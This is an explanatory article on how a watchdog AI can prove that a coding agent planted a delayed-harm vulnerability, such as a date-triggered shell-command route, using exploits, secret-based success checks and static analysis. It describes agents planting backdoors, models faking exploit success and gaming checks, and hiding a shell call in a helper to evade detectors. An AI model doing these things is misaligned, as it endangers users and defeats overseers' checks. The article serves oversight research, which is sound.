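# Partial demonstrations of delayed harm: proving that an AI planted a code vulnerability before anyone uses it

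## What an accusation of delayed harm has to prove

A delayed-harm action is one that an AI system completes now but that causes damage only after some further event. For example, an AI that writes software might add a backdoor that nobody uses for a year, or loosen a security setting that matters only once private files are stored behind it.

One proposed safeguard is a watchdog AI, a second AI system that examines the first one's work and reports dangerous behaviour to people. Its report is an accusation, a specific claim that a named action by another AI is dangerous. A person then has to decide what to do when no data have leaked and no machine has failed, and that person often understands the code less well than either AI does. Acting on a false alarm (an accusation against harmless work) throws away good work and, over time, teaches people to ignore the watchdog, while dismissing a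 true accusation leaves the danger in place. Such cases have begun to occur. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an AI agent under test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and a human maintainer refused it.

### Where the watchdog idea comes from

The arrangement is based on what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, called "AI checks and balances" in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. Karnofsky borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no résumés or references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please, and some want to steal. The child cannot judge a business plan, but the applicants can evaluate and criticise one another. Karnofsky hoped that the child would then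 only need to "verify basic factual claims" to pick the right one.

In Karnofsky's simple example, an AI with aims its makers did not intend might notice a security flaw in a computer system and keep quiet about it until it had found enough others to exploit them. Karnofsky suggested training separate AIs solely to find and patch such flaws, so that revealing one earns an AI more reward than almost anything else it can do. These AIs would have even less to gain from silence if there were several of them, each rewarded for catching what the others missed.

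Cold Takes also gave two ways the scheme could fail. The AIs might coordinate against people, with the watchdog leaving the worst problems unreported. Or the argument between the AIs might become too hard to judge. In the analogy, one adult tells the child that the other is lying, and the other denies it. Karnofsky thought it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out the truth.

An executable demonstration, meaning evidence that a judge can run and watch, is attractive because it gets around the refereeing problem. Suppose a watchdog AI reports that any stranger can read a company's payroll file. It can supply a stranger's request, and the judge can send that request and see whether the payroll file comes back. The judge needs no opinion on which AI argues better. (Against a watchdog that stays silent a demonstration is no help, and an accusation of misleading research gives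 the judge nothing comparable to run.)

People who handle ordinary bug reports already have reason to want a test that runs, because it takes much less human effort to verify than a written hypothesis. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on building exploits for web applications automatically, reports that about 20% of the vulnerabilities submitted to the public bug bounty programme of curl, a widely used file-transfer library, were incorrect and AI-generated. Such programmes invite outsiders to report flaws. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes the same problem as a bottleneck. With more computing power, AI tools can produce more suspected bugs, both true and false, but the number that people can check does not increase.

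### An upload service with a route for 2028

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a service that lets customers upload files. It asks a coding agent, an AI that edits software on its own, to improve how the service handles failed uploads. The agent does this, but its change also does two things nobody asked for.

It adds a maintenance route, which is a web address at which the server answers. When a request arrives there, the server takes the text of one request header (a line of extra information that travels with a web request) and passes it to the shell, the program that carries out operating-system commands. The server does this only after 1 January 2028. In outline:

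```
when a request arrives at /maintenance:
    if today is later than 1 January 2028:
        run the text of the "X-Task" header as a shell command
```

The same change loosens the access rules of a storage bucket, the cloud folder that holds the uploaded files, so people outside the company can read its contents. A watchdog AI examines the change in December 2026 and accuses the coding agent of planting both.

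Both could be called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects many official definitions of the term, several of which cover weaknesses that people trigger by accident as well as those they exploit on purpose. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to get a forbidden result. For the maintenance route, one web request with a command in the right header would be enough. A proof of concept is a minimal input or program offered as evidence that a vulnerability is real.

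A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, but definitions differ on whether someone must have put it there deliberately. NIST defines it as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, with no mention of purpose, while Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* makes intention part of the definition. Under the stricter definition, a watchdog AI that calls something a backdoor is also claiming that someone put it there deliberately.

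Thomas and Francillon break every backdoor into four parts, and argue that it cannot function if any one is missing. The maintenance route has all four:

- The input source is where the activating information comes from. The route has two, the network and the server's clock.
- The trigger is the input, date or circumstance that sets dormant code off, in this case a request to the right address after the right day.
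- The payload is the step that carries the intruder from trigger to forbidden access. The route's payload is the handing of the header text to the shell.
- The privileged state is what the intruder can do at the end, which depends on the command the intruder chose to send.

Anyone testing such a request should use a sandbox rather than the live service. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where suspect code can run without harming anything outside it.

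### The five links

"This change is dangerous" combines five separate claims: the flaw exists (presence), an outsider's input can reach it (reachability), reaching it gives an attacker something (exploitability), someone will use it and do damage (future harm), and the AI planted it on purpose (intent). Each can be true while the next is false. The software industry has many examples of this for the early claims, because suppliers regularly have to explain why a well-known flaw does not affect their product. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five accepted reasons a supplier can give.

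Two of them apply when the faulty code is absent from the shipped software. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may have removed the faulty function, or an automatic scanner may have reported a component that the package does not contain. So a watchdog AI that points to bad lines in a source file still has to show that those lines end up in what the company ships.

Programs often contain vulnerable code that an attacker can't reach. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers contained the flawed code but were safe from Heartbleed, because the random-number function never called that code. In other cases the vulnerable code runs, but no outsider can influence it. CISA gives the example of a logging function that runs only during installation or when hardware fails.

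An outsider's input can also reach the flaw without doing harm. The program may clean the input before the dangerous step, or memory separation may confine the damage to an empty compartment. The line between such protections and unreachability is blurry. CISA classes a built-in firewall that blocks all network access to the flaw as a protection against exploitation, though it seems more natural to say that such a firewall makes the flaw unreachable.

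These judgements are about a product as it stands, which is a serious limit when the harm is delayed. CISA notes that attackers often chain several vulnerabilities together, but its guidance leaves out chains involving future or unknown risks. A function that nothing calls in December 2026 may have a caller by March. A judge of delayed harm needs to know whether the links will hold on the day of the damage, which they can do even if they fail on the day of the review.

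Working exploits do not always lead to harm. According to the overview of the subject by IEEE, the engineers' association, a vulnerability does no damage unless a capable attacker has a way to reach it and attacks. An incident much like the upload service shows this. *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that in March 2021 intruders added code to PHP, the programming language behind almost 80% of websites. Any server running the altered version would have executed commands from a request whose user-agent header began with "zerodium". The software engineer Michael Voříšek spotted the code before it went into production. Cimpanu estimated that even a release would have affected only a small portion of sites, because most PHP servers lag behind the latest version.

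The fifth test, intent, does not depend on the other four. The PHP code was plainly deliberate but harmed nobody, while an honest programming error can pass all four earlier tests and lead to a disastrous theft. Thomas and Francillon conclude that when a backdoor takes the form of a bug, it cannot be distinguished technically from an accidental one, but they count an explicit trigger, such as a check for one hard-coded password, as proof of intent.

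The two parts of the upload-service change leave different links open.

| Link | Maintenance route | Storage bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Little doubt: the lines are there to read, if the released version contains them | Little doubt: the setting is there to read |
| Reachability | In doubt: no request works before the date, and a firewall may shield the address | Little doubt: one request from an outside computer settles it today |
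| Exploitability | Little doubt after the date: the intruder can run commands, within the server's own permissions | In doubt: private documents are worth stealing, public product photos are not |
| Future harm | In doubt: the service may not exist in 2028, and an attacker has to learn of the route | In doubt: someone has to find the bucket while it holds something private |
| Intent | Some doubt: the date is hard to explain innocently, though a clumsy tool for planned maintenance is conceivable | Wide open: a careless mistake would look the same |

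### What one example can prove

An accuser needs only one input that makes the program do something forbidden. A judge can run the program on that input and watch the result, so the accuser's methods and motives don't matter. A defender has to prove much more, namely that no possible input makes the program do something forbidden. A million harmless runs don't prove this, because an untested input might still cause harm.

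There are too many possible inputs to test them all. A text field of only 20 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, has 95²⁰ possible contents, or about 3.6 × 10³⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 10²³ years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds the fair qualification that testing every input in a finite set proves the program correct for that set. Dates are a small enough set to test in full. A century has about 36,500 days, and a tester could run the upload service once with the clock set to each, but could not try every request that might arrive on any of those days.

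A watchdog AI's failure to produce a working exploit does not show that the code is safe, and neither does a coding agent's long record of passed tests, because safety is a claim about every input. Suppliers' "not affected" statements are also claims about every input, and CISA accordingly treats them as assertions that the reader may accept or reject.

All this assumes that the one example is genuine. *PoC-Gym* (2026) had language models write exploits for 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Java software. The models often produced programs that appeared to succeed when run, but some of these programs hard-coded the expected result or imitated the flaw instead of exploiting it. The accuser should therefore have no part in supplying the success check, the automatic test that decides whether a demonstration worked. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a fixed program for this check. Its designers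 reviewed the program by hand and with AI agents, and it is meant to accept a proof only if the proof demonstrates what an attacker could do. The judge still has to trust the checking program, but inspecting a short program is easier than determining whether an AI is acting in good faith.

One example can prove that a vulnerability is present, reachable and exploitable, at least under the conditions of the test, because each of these claims requires only that some input exists. No input can prove future harm, which depends on what people will do in 2028, or intent, which depends on how the code came to be written. Such an example is therefore a partial demonstration, meaning that it proves only some of the five links.

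In an invented example, a judge might give the maintenance route a 90% chance of presence, 70% for reachability given presence, 80% for exploitability given both, 50% for future harm given those three, and 50% for intent given all four. Multiplying the five gives about a 13% chance that the whole accusation is true. A flawless demonstration raises the first three to 100%. If it leaves the other two unchanged, the product is 25%, so the full accusation is still more likely false than true. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to accept the change already has enough reason to refuse it.

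## Building an exploit that shows the flaw works

To prove that the maintenance route is present, reachable and exploitable, a watchdog AI needs one web request that makes the upload service run a stranger's command. In six steps, it can produce this request and give a judge a way to check it.

1. Locate the suspect code. A comparison of the service before and after the coding agent's change brings up the lines that pass header text to the shell. In a larger program, static analysis (examining code without running it) can suggest where to look.
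2. Work out the trigger. The conditions that guard the shell call show what a request needs. It must go to `/maintenance`, carry an `X-Task` header and arrive after 1 January 2028.
3. Write the input. The command in the header should run a harmless script.
4. Choose a success check. The judge's own checking program puts that script on the server. When it runs, the script copies a random text into a particular file, and the checking program looks for the text there afterwards.
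5. Run the request on a clean copy of the changed service. The judge builds the copy in a sandbox from the company's code, sets its clock to 2 January 2028 and sends the request.
6. Run the same request on a copy of the service as it stood before the change.

The judge should build both copies, because a watchdog AI that supplied the test server could have added the flaw itself. Repeating the request with the clock at today's date gives four runs. If the accusation is right about the code, they should come out like this:

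| Version of the service | Clock | Random text in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| With the agent's change | 5 December 2026 | No |
| With the agent's change | 2 January 2028 | Yes |
| Without the change | 5 December 2026 | No |
| Without the change | 2 January 2028 | No |

The two runs dated 2028 differ only in the agent's change, so that change caused the exploit to succeed. The date is also part of the trigger, because it is the only difference between the two runs on the changed service. A judge who saw only the successful run couldn't rule out an older flaw that already let strangers run commands.

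A sandbox test can be misleading if the sandbox differs from the company's real network. For example, if the real network has a firewall in front of `/maintenance` and the sandbox doesn't, the request will work in the test but fail against the live service. The judge needs to copy the firewall rules too, or the test won't show that the flaw is reachable in the live service.

### Ways to decide whether an exploit worked

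Programs in C and similar languages manage their own memory, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the space they reserved. Often nothing visible happens. Testers therefore build the program with a memory-error detector, extra code that stops the program at the first illegal access, and count the resulting crash as success. They don't need to know what the program is for, but each detector catches only certain errors. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, describes an arithmetic flaw in the video decoder dav1d that the usual memory detector misses. Several competing teams had included the detector that does catch it, but only one team handled the flaw correctly. No memory-error detector would catch the maintenance route, because passing a header's text to the shell is not a memory error.

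A secret works better for flaws of that sort. In *Antiproof*, the checking program generates a random secret and sets a task that only a successful intruder could complete. To prove that a flaw lets outsiders read files, the exploit writer must return a secret that the checking program hid in a protected file. To prove that it lets them run commands, the exploit must trigger a script that writes the secret to a file, as in the upload-service test. To prove that it lets them make the server send requests, a listening program must receive the secret from the server and not directly from the exploit writer. The secret is impractical to guess because its 128 random bits have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

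These checks test what the attacker gained, regardless of how, so a few of them cover many flaws. Antiproof's check for running commands applies to nine of the ten types of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. People then have to review only a handful of checking programs and test environments by hand, instead of every accusation.

Some flaws produce neither a crash nor a stolen secret, only a wrong answer, which is noticeable only when compared with the right one. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a short test for a flaw in the Firefox browser. The test passes the number 1337 through a chain of functions. A repaired Firefox returns 0 and the flawed version returns 1337, though neither result looks alarming on its own.

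The same kind of comparison can trace a flaw to a particular change. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, and some of its tasks gave teams a program and a proposed change to it. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counted a flaw in these tasks only if the crash became possible after the organisers applied the change. A change could be responsible for a vulnerability without adding any faulty code. In DARPA's example, the change alters a configuration setting, which switches on vulnerable code already in the program. Loosening a security setting can do harm in the same way. Running the program before and after the change will identify the change as the cause, but it won't show the intent behind it.

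A judge who has no earlier version could compare the suspect code with an AI's repair of it, but risks relying on a bad repair. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools write patches for the competition's flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, such as by ending a loop after a fixed number of rounds. An exploit would fail on such a patched copy, and the judge would wrongly conclude that the patched lines had been the problem.

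### Exploits that only seem to work

*PoC-Gym*, published in February 2026, tested whether language models could write programs that exploit 20 Java flaws. Each program had to check that its attack had worked and print a success marker. The researchers then traced which lines of the target software had run and compared them with the known location of the flaw. Of 338 runs, 116 seemed to succeed, but only 65 of those had reached the flawed code, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. The 65 runs covered 12 of the 20 flaws. Some of them may also be false successes, because a program can run a flawed function without exploiting the flaw.

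The false successes took several forms. For a flaw in unpacking archives, the model wrote its own imitation of the faulty routine and attacked that instead of calling the real one. For another flaw, the model's exploit printed a success message whether or not the attack had worked. A third flaw let attackers slip commands into a program's input, and a newly created file was supposed to show that the attack had worked. The model's exploit created the file through an ordinary, permitted call, so a judge who looked for the file would have wrongly concluded that the attack had succeeded.

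False successes were rarer when static analysis supplied a suspected path through the code and the models had to follow it. Without such a path, 87% of runs seemed to succeed and 37% reached the flaw. With one, 23% seemed to succeed and 15.5% reached it. The proportion of apparent successes that were false fell from 58% to 33%. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the path changed both the models' instructions and the test their programs had to pass.

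*Ulysses*, from October 2026, also found that AI agents are poor judges of their own exploits against web applications. When the agents in *Ulysses* decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, only 42% of their claimed successes were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. *Ulysses* therefore puts the agent on one machine and the target application and success check on another. The agent can send requests to the application and submit its evidence, but network rules stop it from contacting the programs that listen for signs of a break-in, so any connection those programs receive must have come from the application. The upload-service test needs the same separation, because a watchdog AI whose attack program ran on the test server could write the random text into the file directly, without using the maintenance route.

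An AI can still cheat a check that is run separately from it. Ben Asher and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to attack Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. To pass, the exploit had to make a freshly downloaded copy of the engine read a secret file on the checker's computer and write a copy elsewhere, two things the engine should not allow. The researchers had to strengthen the check several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a genuine exploit.

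An exploit can also mislead without anyone being dishonest. Ulysses checks for an effect (a stolen file, a changed database entry, an administrator's session) and not for its cause, so an exploit that works through a different flaw also passes. In the upload-service case, the random text might reach the file through an old bug in the web server while the accused route did nothing. When Ulysses is testing one particular flaw, it also requires the successful request to match that flaw's address and type of attack. For a watchdog AI's accusation, the run without the suspect change is a simpler check. If an old bug were responsible, the text would still appear in that run.

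### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 2025 final of DARPA's competition tested automatic exploit writing on flaws in real open-source programs. The organisers knew where the flaws were and had written and inserted most of them. Seven of 42 teams had qualified. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on programs in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

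A "proof of vulnerability" in this competition was an input that reliably crashed the program. The input reached the software through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of it, and the crash had to come from a problem in the software, not the harness. Of the five links, such a proof establishes presence. It establishes reachability only from the harness, which may accept data that no outsider could send to the live product, and it doesn't show what an attacker would gain.

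DARPA's scoring reflected this. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with the value falling to half by the deadline. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each team's score on a challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6%, and at 25% about 32%. The penalty mattered at the top of the table all the same. Theori, a company whose system sent in bursts of bad patches on a few challenges, lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind the runner-up. The multiplier is still much too lenient to copy for a watchdog AI that reports to people. An AI that raised one false alarm for every true accusation would lose only 6% of its score, while its readers would waste half their investigations.

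The teams together found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total, or 80% of those found). DARPA first announced 70 flaws, but an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects this to 63. Although the article's text also speaks of "63 challenges", Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database, confirm that there were 63 flaws, spread over 48 scored challenges.

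The 86% overstates what AI reasoning contributed. In a later laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues triggered 34 of the 63 flaws by fuzzing alone, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in challenges where the system had a specific change to examine. That is encouraging for watchdog AIs, because one that accuses a particular change would also know which change to examine.

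The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of them in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

A smaller part of the final was closer to judging accusations. The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis reports, each claiming a specific flaw at a specific place in the code, with no exploit attached. Eight were right and five were wrong. A correct verdict was worth up to 1 point. Three teams relied mainly on exploits and called a report correct when one of their own crashes matched it. This approach could confirm true reports but never reject false ones, so those teams left the false reports unanswered or wrongly confirmed them. Team Atlanta, the overall winner, mistakenly matched its crashes to two false reports. Teams that let a language model read the code and decide could answer every report, but they made more errors. The two best of these teams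 got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

### From a crash to an exploit

A crash shows that a program has gone wrong, but often an attacker can't gain anything from it. The flaw may expose a single useless byte, or another layer of protection may stop the attack. Antiproof separates flaws from usable attacks by requiring first a proof of vulnerability, in which the program breaks one of its own security rules under test, and then a proof of exploitability, in which an outsider gains a specific power over a running system. A scan of 50 widely used open-source projects began with 17,574 suspected flaws. Of these, 1,212 yielded a proof of vulnerability and 510 a proof of exploitability.

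The share of proven flaws that were exploitable varied widely. In vLLM, a program for serving language models, 49 of 56 were exploitable, compared with 3 of 180 in the operating system FreeBSD and none of 36 in the machine emulator QEMU. The 510 also depend on the reliability of the checking programs and test environments. At publication, the researchers had selected 100 for review by hand, and 12 had received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

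In early 2026 Anthropic spent two weeks searching the Firefox browser for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Twenty-two vulnerabilities received CVE numbers, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla's engineers had asked for all the crashing inputs in bulk, even when Anthropic wasn't sure that a crash affected security, and some crashes turned out not to.

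Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits that could read and write files on the target computer. The model succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits would have failed against an ordinary copy of Firefox, because they worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, including the internal sandbox that confines a hijacked web page.

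Ben Asher and colleagues describe how one of the two came about. The flaw let one piece of code treat a plain number as the address of an object in memory. At first this was only a nuisance: the engine looked for an object at address 4, found nothing there and crashed. The model then found that an attacker could choose the number. It used this to learn where objects sit in memory, then to read and change memory at will, and finally to run its own code. These later steps were needed to prove that an attacker would gain something, because the crash proved only that the flaw existed.

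Mozilla could act on the reports without exploits. Its engineers named three things that made the reports trustworthy: minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept, and candidate patches. A minimal test case contains little beyond what triggers the fault, so an engineer can run it and see at once what goes wrong. The engineer can also run it on the patched code. This may well be enough for a company deciding whether to reject an AI's change, since rejecting a change takes far less work than proving what an attacker could do with it.

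Anthropic correctly predicted that the models would soon stop being weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, reports that Astra averaged a 100% success rate on single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

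In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. To prove success, the models again had to recover a secret, this time the password hash (a scrambled form of a password) of an administrator account in the research department's part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

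The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' protective features did not run in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach its protected services without first breaking in from outside. The stolen hash proves that the models could take over the network from that position, but not that an outsider could have got there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

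Even so, with models like these available, a judge can now ask an accuser to provide the exploit. Early in 2026, a watchdog AI could reasonably have said that a flaw was real but that it couldn't turn the flaw into an exploit.

### Why a failed attempt does not clear the code

A judge who asks for an exploit and doesn't get one may wrongly dismiss the accusation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into the Zero Energy network, so someone who had tested the network with that model alone might have called it secure. The newer models then broke in every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards even the successful runs as a lower bound on what these models can do.

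Many failures have mundane causes. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some teams' systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded valid proofs. Other systems ran out of disk space while building Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte. In the upload-service case, the accusation would fail if the tester forgot to change the clock.

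An exploit writer can also misread the code. Ulysses tested its agent on rConfig, a web application in which a logged-in user could download files from outside the intended folder. Without any hint, the agent found the faulty lines, but a component that blocks this kind of attack in other parts of the program misled it, and it never established that the download page was open to attack. When it started from static-analysis findings or from the public description of the flaw, it produced a working exploit. Across 25 real flaws, the agent succeeded on 10 with the public description and on 4 with no hint.

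These rates make it possible to estimate how much a failure should count. Let p be the judge's probability, before the test, that the flaw is exploitable, and s the chance that the attempt would succeed if it is. If the success check never accepts a false exploit, the probability after a failed attempt is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a flaw is real, and an exploit writer then tries and fails to exploit it. If the exploit writer has Ulysses's success rate of 10 in 25, the judge should lower the estimate to about 38%. With a rate of 4 in 25, the estimate should fall only to about 46%, and with a rate of 95% on real flaws, it should fall to about 5%. Repeated failures are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because the same model tends to fail for the same reason each time.

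Such a rate comes from ordinary flaws, but an AI that plants a flaw can choose one that exploit writers are bad at exploiting. Then s may be close to zero, however well the exploit writer does on benchmarks. Two of the curl flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge hint at what such a flaw could look like. They could be triggered only by data that had gone through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and none of the seven teams produced it. Those teams at least had everything they needed to work out the input. If a backdoor opens only with a secret key that is nowhere in the code, a failed attempt to exploit it is almost no evidence against a flaw.

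## Static analysis of code and security settings

A failed exploit doesn't settle whether an accusation is true, but static analysis can still support the accusation. It traces how an outsider's input could reach a dangerous operation and lists the conditions the input must meet on the way. If all the conditions can hold at once, a program can often find an input that meets them, and the judge can run the code on that input.

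### From a request header to the shell

Analysts call the place where untrusted data enters a program a source, and an operation that is dangerous in an outsider's hands a sink. In the upload service, the source is the text of a request header and the sink is the shell. With the intermediate steps written out, the maintenance route looks like this:

```
1  path = address in the request
2  if path is "/maintenance":
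3      task = text of the "X-Task" header
4      day = today's date, from the server's clock
5      if day is later than 1 January 2028:
6          run task as a shell command
```

An analyst can trace the data backwards from line 6, which passes `task` to the shell. Line 3 sets `task` from the header, which is written by whoever sends the request. Nothing between lines 3 and 6 changes or rejects the text, so if the program reaches line 6, the shell can receive text from a stranger unchanged.

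Symbolic execution can settle whether it does. Instead of running the program on one particular request, the analysis gives each input a symbol, follows the branches, and records what must be true of the symbols for the program to go each way. Let p be the address, t the header text and d the date, counted in days from 1 January 1970, the starting point of most servers' clocks. On that count 1 January 2028 is day 21,184, so the program reaches line 6 only if

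p = "/maintenance" and d > 21,184

The analyst also requires t to be the command that starts the judge's harmless script. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then return p = "/maintenance", t = the script's command and d = 21,185, which is 2 January 2028. These are the request and clock setting used in the earlier exploit test, and nobody had to guess the date.

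The answer includes the date only because the analyst treated the clock as an input. If the analyst had fixed the clock at 5 December 2026, which is day 20,792, the conditions would have contradicted each other, and the tool would have reported that no request can reach the shell. That result is true today but will become false in 2028. To analyze a delayed-harm action, the analyst needs to use a symbol for anything that can change later, including the clock, the settings files and the replies of other computers.

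The same method can clear code of an accusation. Suppose the company's server runs a check before line 1 that rejects every request from outside the office network. Only requests from inside the network can now reach line 1, and the accusation holds only if the sender is outside it, so no request meets both conditions. An analysis that looked only at the six lines above would have raised a false alarm.

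The method is hard to apply to large programs because each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible paths, so thirty conditions give about a billion. Some conditions are also easy to check but practically impossible to solve, such as a comparison between a scrambled password and a stored value.

For at least one kind of flaw, AI models now find more just by reading the code than solvers do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four methods on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about how it should behave, usually without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for 21 known bugs. Given only the source code, the model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by exploring the code freely and 8 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. It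 found none by directing a symbolic execution engine or by fuzzing.

When the researchers told the model which rule to check, informal proofs found all 21 bugs and free exploration found 20. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading, but the engine confirmed only two. These results apply less to the maintenance route, where any analyst would list the shell as a sink, whereas a logic bug may have no operation that looks dangerous.

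Even in this test, reading the code only raised a suspicion. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the patched and unpatched programs gave different results. This check was a little generous, because the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and the researchers assumed that a successful one reflected correct reasoning.

### Why so many findings are wrong

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on whole software projects. Five were research tools built around language models, four were traditional analysers that apply rules written by people, and two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). The researchers measured how many of 265 known flaws each detector found. They then ran the detectors on 24 current open-source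 projects or parts of projects, including pieces of the Linux kernel, to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's warnings that were wrong.

The table gives the results for the two agents and for two widely used traditional tools, CodeQL and Semgrep.

| Tool | Known flaws found: C/C++ | Known flaws found: Java | Wrong warnings: C/C++ | Wrong warnings: Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
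| Claude Code | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 7% | 100% | 93% |

The research tools built around language models had false discovery rates of 79% to 100%, including the versions that ran on GPT-5.4. Across all the tools, about 92% of the warnings that the researchers sampled were wrong (5,896 of 6,442).

Codex's low rates should be treated with some caution because they rest on only 44 warnings, 9 of them wrong, and Codex itself labelled every warning in the study as true or false, including its own. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them, but that figure covers all the tools tested. Codex also seems to have investigated more before issuing a warning, taking about 32 actions (opening files, searching and so on) per warning, compared with about 21 for Claude Code.

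The most common error was misjudging what a piece of code does, which caused 63% of the wrong warnings. For example, the research tool IRIS classified Java's `Map.put`, which stores a value in a lookup table, as a dangerous operation. The version of IRIS running GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 errors of this type, so the 63% partly reflects how many wrong warnings IRIS gave.

Another 15% of the wrong warnings came from losing track of data as it passed between functions, as with the office-network check. In one case, Claude Code reported that a Linux function failed to release some memory when it stopped early, but missed that the function's caller releases the memory in that case. CodeQL made this type of error more often than any other. A further 9% came from overlooking a protection on the path, such as a step that cleans the input.

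In one of the stranger errors, a language model reported a flaw in the text editor Vim on an execution path that cannot exist. Vim contains two functions with the same name, one each for the Windows and Haiku operating systems, and any compiled copy includes only one of them. The model treated the first of two consecutive calls to this function as a call to the Haiku version and the second as a call to the Windows version.

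The detectors also missed flaws, often because they didn't recognise a project's own functions. When Li and colleagues specified which functions in a project reserve and release memory, Codex's success on one type of flaw rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96% and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. An AI could exploit this weakness to hide a backdoor by putting the shell call inside a helper function called `sync_state`. A tool that looks for known shell functions but doesn't follow the helper would not flag the maintenance route.

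In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) compared an agent running three smaller, freely available models with Bandit, a traditional analyser for Python code, and concluded that the agent wasn't a suitable replacement. They scored the agent against Bandit's output, though, so a real flaw that only the agent found would have counted against it.

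A judge should therefore treat a static finding as a lead until someone has run the input predicted to trigger the flaw. Even reports from much stronger models need this check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

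### BinaryAudit: looking for backdoors without the source code

Sometimes a watchdog AI has only the compiled program to examine, for example because a supplier keeps the source code secret. Compilation discards most of the names and structure that help a reader. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) used their BinaryAudit benchmark to test whether AI agents could find backdoors without the source code.

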